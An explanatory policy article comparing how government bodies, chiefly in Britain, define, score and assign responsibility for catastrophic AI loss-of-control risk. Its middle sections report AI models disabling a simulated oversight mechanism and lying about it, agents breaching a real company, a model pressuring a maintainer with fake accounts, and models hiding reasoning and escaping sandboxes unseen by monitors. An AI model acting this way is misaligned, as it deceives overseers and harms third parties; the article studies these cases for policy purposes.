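# How Government Bodies Define Catastrophic AI Risk, and What Goes Wrong When the Definitions Differ

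## What loss of control means and what a definition does in government

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer adequately direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Governments that plan for it generally treat it as a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm above some very high level. They define that level differently, by number of deaths, financial loss, a score on a scale, or whether the damage is permanent. They also differ on what has to go wrong and who should respond.

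The phrase mostly concerns the newest systems, known as frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can handle many kinds of task, at or near the most capable level of its time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by an international group under Chinese and British leads, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

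A model by itself only returns an output, such as text or code. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a model, that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, such as running code or using accounts. A person can usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. An agent's mistake can do harm before anyone can step in, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI for policymakers.

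Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise when the training objective only roughly captures what developers want. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but does not always lead to it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues its developers' goals stays controllable, but that developers might also keep a misaligned system under control with strong enough safety measures.

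### A working definition

RAND, an American research institute, has published a definition of loss of control meant for emergency planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

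The words "autonomous" and "general-purpose" in RAND's definition exclude a faulty thermostat or a program that only trades shares. The results must also be unintended, which excludes cases where a criminal gets what he wanted from a chatbot. Because the results need only be potentially catastrophic, an event still counts if responders contain it in time. The loose term is "adequately", which RAND gives no way to measure. The definition also doesn't say whether people can regain control, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

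Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, quote RAND's wording among others and object that writers on the subject often don't explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, because AI has disrupted it, even if no AI system has gained control of anything. They accept the implication that losses of this kind have existed for a long time. This definition is probably too broad for a ministry deciding when to alert its minister urgently. For that purpose, the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a plainer definition of control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it.

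One part of Chin and colleagues' argument applies to government. Control always belongs to somebody, and one party can lose it while another keeps it. Suppose a developer can no longer predict what its agent will do, but the company that owns the data centre can still cut the power. Uuk and colleagues test whether developers can reliably predict or steer the system, so they would count this as a loss of control, but an emergency planner might reasonably disagree.

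### How it differs from misuse and from system failure

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The system may work exactly as that person wishes, and the authorities have someone to find, arrest or sanction. In an ordinary system failure, nobody intends harm and the system does its job badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the examples of legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents and an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. After such a failure, a regulator or court can order the company that built or ran the system to fix the fault, withdraw the product or pay compensation.

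Both kinds of event therefore have an owner who can be ordered to act and can normally comply. With loss of control, however, even the company responsible for the system may be unable to carry out an order to shut it down.

Intent alone does not distinguish loss of control from other AI failures. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides harm from AI into intentional harm, which includes misuse and attacks on AI systems, and unintentional harm, which includes AI failures. Loss of control in RAND's sense would also have to count as unintentional, like the invented precedents. It differs from them because oversight no longer constrains the system.

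The categories also overlap. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something like a web page, and an agent that reads the page starts acting against its own user. The attacker intended harm, but to the user the agent is out of control. Malfunctions can lead to loss of control too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, allow for two triggers, misalignment and "pure malfunctions", and the second could still occur if researchers had solved misalignment completely. Uuk and colleagues note that some of the abilities that would help a system escape control, such as persuading people or copying itself to new machines, would also help a human attacker. In the first hours of an incident, officials may be unable to tell which kind they are facing.

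### The bodies that use the term

Five kinds of public body deal with loss of control, and each had a job before the term arrived.

- Science ministries and AI security institutes study the technology. The institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks.
- Emergency planners keep the risk register, which is a government's list of serious risks, usually scored for likelihood and impact and assigned to an owner. They prepare the response.
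- Defence ministries prepare for armed conflict, and they need to keep command over any AI systems that their own forces use.
- Intelligence and cyber security agencies look for threats, chiefly hostile states and other attackers, and warn those who have to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the methods of such warning work to AI, with a graded scale whose fifth level is a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms".
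- Regulators and legislators write legal duties for companies and enforce them.

Several of these bodies also took the term "loss of control" from elsewhere. Stix and colleagues looked for a settled definition in documents from other safety-critical fields and found none. The term can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flightpath in aviation, or to unauthorised access to personal data in cyber security. American defence documents use it for an adversary gaining control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon, but also for lost or stolen information and for mishaps in air combat. An air force officer and a data protection official could therefore discuss loss of control in the same meeting, each using an official definition unrelated to AI escaping human control.

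### What a definition does in government

Officials use a definition to decide who is responsible for a risk. *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, last updated by the UK Government in August 2023, sets out Britain's rules for this in unusual detail. The Cabinet Office designates a lead government department for each type of emergency. That department has to watch for the risk, assess it, try to prevent it, plan and hold exercises for it, and run the response and, in many cases, the recovery. Its minister answers to Parliament for how well it does this.

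The cause of an event can change which department leads the response, even when the physical harm is the same. If a dangerous disease breaks out naturally in England or escapes from a laboratory by accident, the health department leads. If someone releases a biological agent on purpose, the Home Office, the interior ministry, normally leads, though the environment department handles attacks on the water supply. Severity can also change who leads. Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* records the government's decision to keep lead departments for catastrophic risks but to expect the Cabinet Office to provide leadership in the response. Whether an AI incident counts as catastrophic therefore affects who leads the response to it.

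The British department that leads on a risk also has to score it. It must describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk with highly unlikely extremes left out, and then estimate its likelihood and impact. This is hard to do for a risk that nobody has described as an event. The wording of a definition also affects which evidence an assessor looks at. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They considered only systems that actively resist human oversight and seek power, and left out the gradual version, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. An assessor who cared mainly about the gradual version would have needed different studies and might have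 reached a different verdict.

A reporting threshold is the level of harm or type of event at which a developer must tell a public authority about an incident. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents," which include loss of control. Government planners need a similar threshold for deciding when to start an emergency response, but RAND found no clear one.

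Funding tends to go to risks that a department owns and has scored. The department will have a much weaker case when it asks the finance ministry for money to address a risk that is on nobody's list. Legal powers depend most strictly on definitions. A regulator can investigate, issue orders or impose fines only where the facts fit the words of a statute or licence, however alarming those facts are.

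### Five questions for comparing definitions

The official definitions differ in many small ways, but the differences with practical consequences come down to how each body answers these questions.

1. What causes the event? The candidates include misalignment, a pure malfunction, an outside attacker, and people's own growing reliance on AI. RAND requires only that the results be unintended.
2. How bad must it be? Stix and colleagues sort the scenarios in the literature into a "deviation", which causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage but which people can still contain at a price, and a "strict" one, for which their example is human extinction. Official definitions can fall anywhere along that range.
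3. Can it be reversed? The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, while several scientific definitions see no clear way back. For an emergency planner the point is very practical, because planners have to prepare for recovery, and a definition that rules recovery out leaves them with half a plan.
4. Over what period do officials assess it? UK planners separate an acute risk, a discrete event that needs an emergency response, from a chronic one, a continuous long-term pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often than all at once, which would make it awkward to file under either heading.
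5. Who must act? It could be the developer, the organisation using the system, a lead department, a military commander or a regulator. Some definitions name nobody.

### One power cut, three responses

An ordinary power failure shows how much can depend on the answers. Late on 20 March 2025, a fire broke out at the North Hyde electricity substation in west London. More than 70,000 homes and businesses lost power and Heathrow Airport closed, according to the *North Hyde Review* by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system.

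The first response allowed for an attack. On 21 March, the Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command was leading the enquiries, although officers were not treating the fire as suspicious, according to the force's *Update on police response to fire in Hayes*. The police cited the substation's location, the effect on critical national infrastructure and the command's specialist resources. According to NESO's *North Hyde Review Interim Report*, the police reported four days later that they had found no evidence of anything suspicious.

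Meanwhile the energy department and Ofgem, the energy regulator, had commissioned NESO to review the outage as an accident, with an initial report due within six weeks. NESO's final report, published on 2 July, traced the fire to a preventable technical fault. On the same day Ofgem (2025) opened an enforcement investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission, the company responsible for the substation. Ofgem relied on section 9(2) of the Electricity Act 1989, which requires the company to develop and maintain an efficient system, and on a licence condition about adequate resources. It also ordered an independent audit of the company's most critical equipment. Ofgem stressed that opening the investigation implied no finding of guilt.

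| Question | As a possible attack | As an accident | As a regulatory breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | Did anyone start the fire on purpose? | Which part failed, and why? | Did the company neglect a legal duty? |
| How bad must it be? | An attempt could be enough | Bad enough to disrupt essential services | No minimum harm, if the company broke a duty |
| Can it be reversed? | Makes little difference to guilt | Central: how fast can power and flights return? | Makes little difference to liability |
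| Over what period? | The hours and days around the fire | The outage and the months of review after it | The upkeep of the site before the fire |
| Who must act? | Police, and the Home Office if it is terrorism | The energy department, NESO and the network companies | Ofgem, then the company |

These three ways of seeing the fire did not conflict in practice. For each, there was a responsible body with staff and powers, and firefighters did not have to wait for agreement about the cause. Proof of an attack would have involved the Home Office, but the energy department would have kept its role, because the UK Government list makes the energy department responsible for disrupted electricity supplies in Great Britain whether the cause is a fault or a malicious attack.

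## Science ministries and AI security institutes

Science ministries and AI security institutes treat loss of control as a question about the technology, testing what a model can do and what it tends to do. Their main reference text is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supplies part of the secretariat, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. But an independent team writes the text, so the report's definition is not necessarily any government's view.

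### The definition and how it changed

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes hypothetical future scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems run "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the first half of that wording but changes the second to describe regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

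Because of the word "anyone's", the definition does not apply if even one party, such as the owner of a data centre, can still switch the system off.

Because of the change in the second half, some events would fall under one wording but not the other. Suppose an agent has spread through a cloud provider, and the only sure remedy is to shut the provider down for a week, along with the hospitals and banks that depend on it. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this event because there is a clear path back, while the 2026 wording includes it because that path is extremely costly. The newer version suits emergency planners better because it allows for recovery. But it sets no threshold for "extremely costly", and officials may not know how much harm a shutdown will do until it has happened.

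*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposed response framework, adopts the 2026 definition on the ground that it covers only catastrophic or existential cases. The definition is probably broader than that. It sets a threshold for how hard recovery is, not for how much harm occurs, and the report describes the scenarios as varying in severity.

The report includes more causes than RAND, which requires the results to be unintended. It also covers cases where someone designs or instructs a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. But its loss-of-control chapter leaves out the gradual handover of decisions to AI, which the report partly covers under risks to human autonomy.

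The Singapore AI Safety Institute's edition of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", in its definition of loss of control, although it came out in July, five months after the newer international definition. It also covers more kinds of event, with people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems or AI systems slowly accumulating economic, cultural and governmental influence. An official in Singapore could therefore classify a slow handover of government decisions as loss of control, while a British official following the international report would classify it as a human autonomy risk.

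### The 2026 judgement on current systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control. Systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. In February 2026 it judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

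The evidence for that was mixed. In one laboratory experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But agents lost track of longer tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report also found that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control is. Its predecessor, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had recorded broad agreement that known systems posed no significant risk of it.

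Part of the February judgement is already out of date. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations expert body, examined the breach in its first brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in a real system. According to the February report, such behaviour had appeared only in rudimentary forms in laboratories.

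The UN panel also uses a lower threshold for loss of control. Under its definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" it, however easy or hard it would be to regain control. Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and co-chairs the panel, yet their definitions, published seven months apart, differ. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and its finding is compatible with the February judgement because people did stop the agents.

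Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem in the model, and sidelined the established remedy of making companies liable. The panel did call neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the breach. Still, the objection identifies a real bias in the scientific framing. An institute that tests models will mostly find faults in models, and can say less about whether a company neglected its security.

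### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

A capability test measures whether a model can do something when asked. No laboratory can safely stage a real loss of control, so testers identify the abilities a system would need for it, such as evading oversight or copying itself to new machines, and break each ability into tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces results from 2025 AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other steps towards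 replicating themselves. The report defines each ability only by observable behaviour, so testers do not have to decide whether a model "wants" anything.

A propensity test measures whether a model does something harmful without being asked. The *Singapore Consensus* describes propensities as how often, and why, AI systems use abilities that undermine control. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports one such test, run before OpenAI released the model. Testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated its surroundings, so no action could reach the outside world. The testers switched off the filters that normally block such activity, then looked for attacks on targets outside the exercise, including supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on. GPT-6 Astra attempted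 unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

Simulations are weaker evidence because the model may have recognised that it was in one. An incident in July 2026 gave AISI a chance to examine this problem. During one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests with live internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs.

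In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, given that Mythos 5 had behaved the same way towards real people.

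### Why test before there is any harm

The best argument for the scientific framing is that it lets a government body detect danger before anyone gets hurt. Planners usually learn about a hazard from earlier disasters, and police need at least a suspicion. Testers need only the model, so no other kind of body can do the same for a risk that has never fully materialised. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how developers use such findings to strengthen their safeguards.

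Early detection depends on having enough time and a safe place to test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that fast development and soaring computing costs were putting pressure on evaluators. The July incidents revealed a worse problem, which was that the tests themselves had become dangerous. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its testing by 1 October, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor evaluations in real time and reassessing their design.

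### Models that are harder to monitor

AISI's latest work is about overseeing models after they pass testing and people start using them. A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. An agent is monitorable to the extent that a monitor would catch it misbehaving. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to assess how this kind of oversight might weaken.

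On 2 December the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which tracks the properties that monitoring depends on across AISI's pre-release tests and concludes that many of them are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the main experiments.

One experiment tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would miss any reasoning done this way. The researchers measured difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model they had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. In another experiment, they told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent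 models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the result does not show how often a model would hide something unprompted.

The researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the most weakly protected version, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网. Earlier models had stayed below 15%, and a newer model that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT reached 32%.

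The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### From a test score to a risk

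A risk register needs a likelihood and an impact, and none of these figures is either. To turn the 45% into a probability for the coming year, an assessor would have to know how many agents are running, how often an agent would try to escape without being told to, and how many sandboxes are as weak as the one in the test. An institute can use propensity tests to study how often agents would try to escape, but it has little information about the other two.

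Impact is even harder to assess, because it depends on where people deploy the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three relevant factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. The same model could do far more damage with access to cloud infrastructure than as a customer service chatbot. A laboratory that receives a model before release cannot observe any of these factors. The report therefore describes it as difficult to set the point at which a model is dangerous enough to justify mandatory safeguards.

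The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stresses that AISI's trends report shows what AI systems can do and makes no policy recommendations. Someone else has to turn the test results into a scenario, score it and make someone responsible for it.

### DSIT's register and the government's toolkit

In Britain that job falls at least partly to DSIT, which keeps an AI risk register. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the register covers AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and that it includes loss-of-control scenarios. The answer does not describe the scenarios, give their scores or identify who is responsible for them, and the register itself does not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether DSIT uses the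 international report's definition, how AISI's results affect the scores, or whether the "scenarios" are detailed accounts or single-line entries.

Far more is public about a similarly named document, the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026. It helps officials manage the risks of their own AI projects and defines a risk as a potential future event that affects the project's objectives. The toolkit sorts these risks into nine categories, including financial loss, unfairness, weak security and harm to people or the environment. Officials score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores.

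The top impact score is "catastrophic". In the version published by the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a financial loss of more than £1 million reaches that level, and so does more than 24 hours of downtime. A benefits chatbot that goes offline for a day and a half therefore gets the same impact score as any worse event. The overall score multiplies likelihood by impact, so a catastrophic event with a probability below 5% scores 1 × 5, the same as an outage of under an hour that is almost certain to happen.

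This is sensible enough for a team deciding whether to buy a chatbot, and the toolkit doesn't claim to cover national catastrophes. But DSIT handles both kinds of "AI risk". The toolkit encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with a DSIT team, which also prepares common scenarios for "high-level AI risks". An official who asks DSIT for its AI risk scenarios could mean either the register's or the toolkit's.

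The toolkit and the international report also make opposite assumptions about control. The toolkit's remedies for an AI tool that performs badly include procedures to bypass or deactivate it. The international report defines the danger as beginning when deactivation no longer works or is no longer practical.

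## Emergency planners and national risk registers

British officials assess possible national emergencies in the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government also publishes a public version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 95 risks, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites. An AI system escaping human control is almost certainly not one of them, and the scoring method would make it hard to add.

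### The British method, step by step

Officials first ask government departments, the devolved administrations, government scientists, universities, industry and others which risks belong on the list (Cabinet Office, *Risk assessment methodology*, 2023). Each risk then becomes the responsibility of one department. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that the department handling a subject day to day should have the most relevant expertise and contacts.

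The owner next writes the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is quite specific. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, planners assume that up to half the population falls ill.

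The owner then scores the scenario from 1 to 5, once for likelihood and once for impact.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The period is two years for malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, and five years for non-malicious ones, such as accidents and floods. The government uses a shorter period for malicious risks because they can change much more quickly. In the three middle bands, the upper limit is five times the lower one, so the owner needs only a rough estimate.

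The seven dimensions of impact are human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences. The guide describes a score of 5 only generally, as large numbers of casualties and high economic costs. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) put the top band at more than 1,000 deaths and, for economic cost, tens of billions of pounds. This economic threshold is at least 10,000 times the £1 million loss that counts as "catastrophic" in the government's toolkit for its own AI projects.

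Finally, panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review the assessments. According to the Cabinet Office, the full assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022 drew on 25,000 pieces of data. Since the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials have reassessed risks more regularly, so a new risk should not have to wait years for the next full assessment.

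### Where Britain puts AI

The 2025 register classed AI as a chronic risk, and chronic risks do not go through these steps. The UK government covers 26 of them in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It does not score their likelihood or impact, on the ground that such scoring works less well for systemic, long-lasting problems. It is meant to help departments and businesses think ahead, and it warns that the mitigations it lists may not be current government policy.

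The entry on AI focuses on frontier models. Its definition covers "outpacing safety measures", misuse, and disruption to society and the economy. Most of the evidence concerns biased outputs, tampering with training data, disinformation, fraud, child abuse images and lost jobs. The entry also links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, but in both cases a person is using AI as a tool.

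The entry comes closest to loss of control with the phrase "outpacing safety measures." It doesn't describe a system acting against its operators, even though it cites AISI, which studies that risk, as a mitigation. More surprisingly, it also leaves out gradual loss of control, which would fit naturally in a document about slow erosion.

In the 2026 register, AI appears mainly as an influence on other risks. The UK government's guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, and it requires the owner of each acute risk to show how chronic risks make that risk worse. For example, the department responsible for the risk of cyber attacks on water companies should consider that AI can automate attacks and let less skilled people carry them out. This requirement sensibly spreads attention to AI across many departments, but it gives none of them the job of assessing an emergency that an AI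 system itself causes.

The guide describes seven new entries in the 2026 register:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure", based on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- interference in democracy
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

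Defence Online (2026) also counted seven. None of them is loss of control, and the 2025 edition does not appear to have included it either. In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis answered, without committing either way, that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, that AI is listed among the chronic risks, and that the science department has its own AI register.

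The government's position has since changed. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It describes loss-of-control risk as a situation "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This wording does not require any minimum harm or duration, so it would cover an agent that evaded a monitor for an hour. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Ministers now talk about loss of control as something to prepare for, but the public register still treats AI as a background condition.

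### Trying to score loss of control

Suppose a department tries to add the cloud scenario from the previous section to the national risk register. In that scenario, stopping an agent means a week-long shutdown that also disrupts hospitals and banks.

The owner must first decide whether the risk is malicious, a word British planners use for threats from people who seek to do harm. If the agent is misaligned and nobody wanted this to happen, the risk is non-malicious and the owner assesses it over five years, like a flood. But the government assesses malicious threats over two years because they change quickly, and AI changes quickly too. The agent might also behave like an attacker, looking for weak passwords and avoiding detection, so its behaviour would fit the malicious group even though its origin does not.

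This choice can change the score a good deal. The table below uses invented probabilities to show the effect.

| Assumed probability | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% every year | 0.8%, score 2 | 2.0%, score 3 |
| 0.2% in the first year, doubling each year | 0.6%, score 2 | 6.1%, score 4 |

In the second row, the owner's belief is the same in both columns, but the score is 2 over one period and 4 over the other. A risk that grows as the technology improves will look much smaller over two years than over a longer period. The choice of period matters less for a flood risk, which changes little from year to year.

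Planners could avoid this problem by making two entries. The register already lists a cyber attack on data infrastructure separately from other disruption to it, although the damage might be similar. One entry could cover an attacker releasing an AI agent on purpose, and the other could cover a misaligned agent.

The worst case is harder to set for loss of control over AI than for floods, where planners have long records of past events. The international report's definition of loss of control allows for a wide range of outcomes, and the House of Lords Library describes both the likelihood and the impact as uncertain.

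If the owner chooses the week-long shutdown, the entry will look a lot like the register's existing "digital resilience failure" entry, and reviewers could reasonably ask why the country needs both. If the owner chooses a case in which people never regain control, the reviewers may remove it as a highly unlikely extreme. Experts disagree about whether it is that unlikely, so the decision could depend on who sits on the panel.

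Even if the panel accepts the more severe case, the impact scale cannot show how severe it is, because a disaster that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 20 million both fall in the top band for deaths. The likelihood scale has a similar problem at the bottom, where everything below 0.2% scores 1. A one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction would therefore sit in the same square as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a very bad chemical accident. This matters little for most entries, because few could get much worse than the worst-case scenario in the register. But some experts worry about loss of control mainly because of the possible outcomes beyond that scenario.

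Using several scenarios would help. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from a review of the national assessment method, recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty actively. Pandemic planning shows the danger of relying on a single scenario, because the reasonable worst case before Covid-19 assumed influenza. The Cabinet Office reports that planners have since begun to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. For AI, planners could similarly list the ways an escaped agent might spread, such as stolen passwords, software updates and rented computing power, and prepare to block each of them, rather than settle on one theory of why it escapes.

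The last problem is who should own the entry. DSIT would be an obvious choice because it knows the technology. But when an MP asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control, Kanishka Narayan, then a DSIT minister, answered in March 2026 by describing AISI's research and the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for work on making AI follow human goals. He did not name a lead department, an emergency plan or an exercise.

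By September, Narayan was Minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The Cabinet Office would be a plausible owner of the risk because it already leads in catastrophic emergencies, but it usually expects a specialist department to do the detailed planning. The Home Office has a claim if the incident looks like an attack, as does the health department if hospitals are failing. The owner named on the register would have to write the scenario, though not run every part of the response, and it is unclear which department that would be.

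### Preparing for consequences whatever the cause

Emergency planners can reasonably reply to much of this that they don't need to predict the cause. According to the UK government's guide, the country prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services and harm to health, "regardless of their cause". Planners call this an all-hazards approach. They maintain national stockpiles and teams of expert responders that can help in almost any emergency, and they ask organisations to plan for several failures at once, such as losing power and water together.

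In the cloud scenario, this would help a great deal. A hospital that loses its computer systems needs paper records, spare staff and a way to contact other hospitals, whether the cause is an AI agent, a criminal gang or a faulty update. A bank needs a way for customers to get cash. Officials can arrange this without agreeing on a definition of loss of control. The approach also helps protect against disasters that nobody put on the register.

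It works less well for stopping the agent. Unlike a flood, an agent might react to responders by copying itself elsewhere when engineers start deleting it. It might also come back when they restore a system from a backup that contains it. Responders might also be coordinating their work through the same cloud provider.

The cloud scenario is also unusual in emergency planning because most of the damage comes from the response. The agent may have broken very little by the time ministers have to decide whether to cut off hospitals and banks for a week. They would need to know how fast the agent is spreading, what it could do next and whether a smaller shutdown would be enough, and stockpiles would not help them find out. Planners face a milder version of this problem in a pandemic, when a lockdown also does harm, but there they have a disease-specific plan and specialist advisers.

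The government appears to accept that general preparation is not enough. In its October announcement, the Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Responding would take new expertise and capabilities, and the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are working out what the response should be. The all-hazards approach supports preparing hospitals and power companies without waiting for a perfect definition, but it is a weak reason to leave loss of control off the register, because the register is how a department gets the job of writing the specific plan.

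The approach also does nothing about gradual loss of control, which might never produce an emergency. If officials slowly lost the ability to run the benefits system without AI, no single day would be bad enough to activate an emergency plan.

### How the United States sets its thresholds

American assessments also separate emergencies from long-term problems. The Department of Homeland Security's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011) considered only events with a distinct beginning and end, and excluded chronic social concerns. It sorted 23 types of event into three categories: natural, technological or accidental, and adversarial. These criteria would have excluded a gradual loss of control over AI. A sudden loss of control would have raised the same question as in Britain, whether to classify an AI agent's actions as accidental or adversarial.

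The American thresholds determined whether an event counted at all, unlike the British ones, which determine its score. The threshold was $100 million in losses for hurricanes, earthquakes and floods, and $1 billion for a cyber attack on data. A cyber attack with physical effects needed only one death or $100 million in losses. Suppose an AI agent caused $500 million in losses by corrupting company records. If officials treated that as a cyber attack on data, it would fall below the threshold. The same losses from an attack that damaged power stations would qualify.

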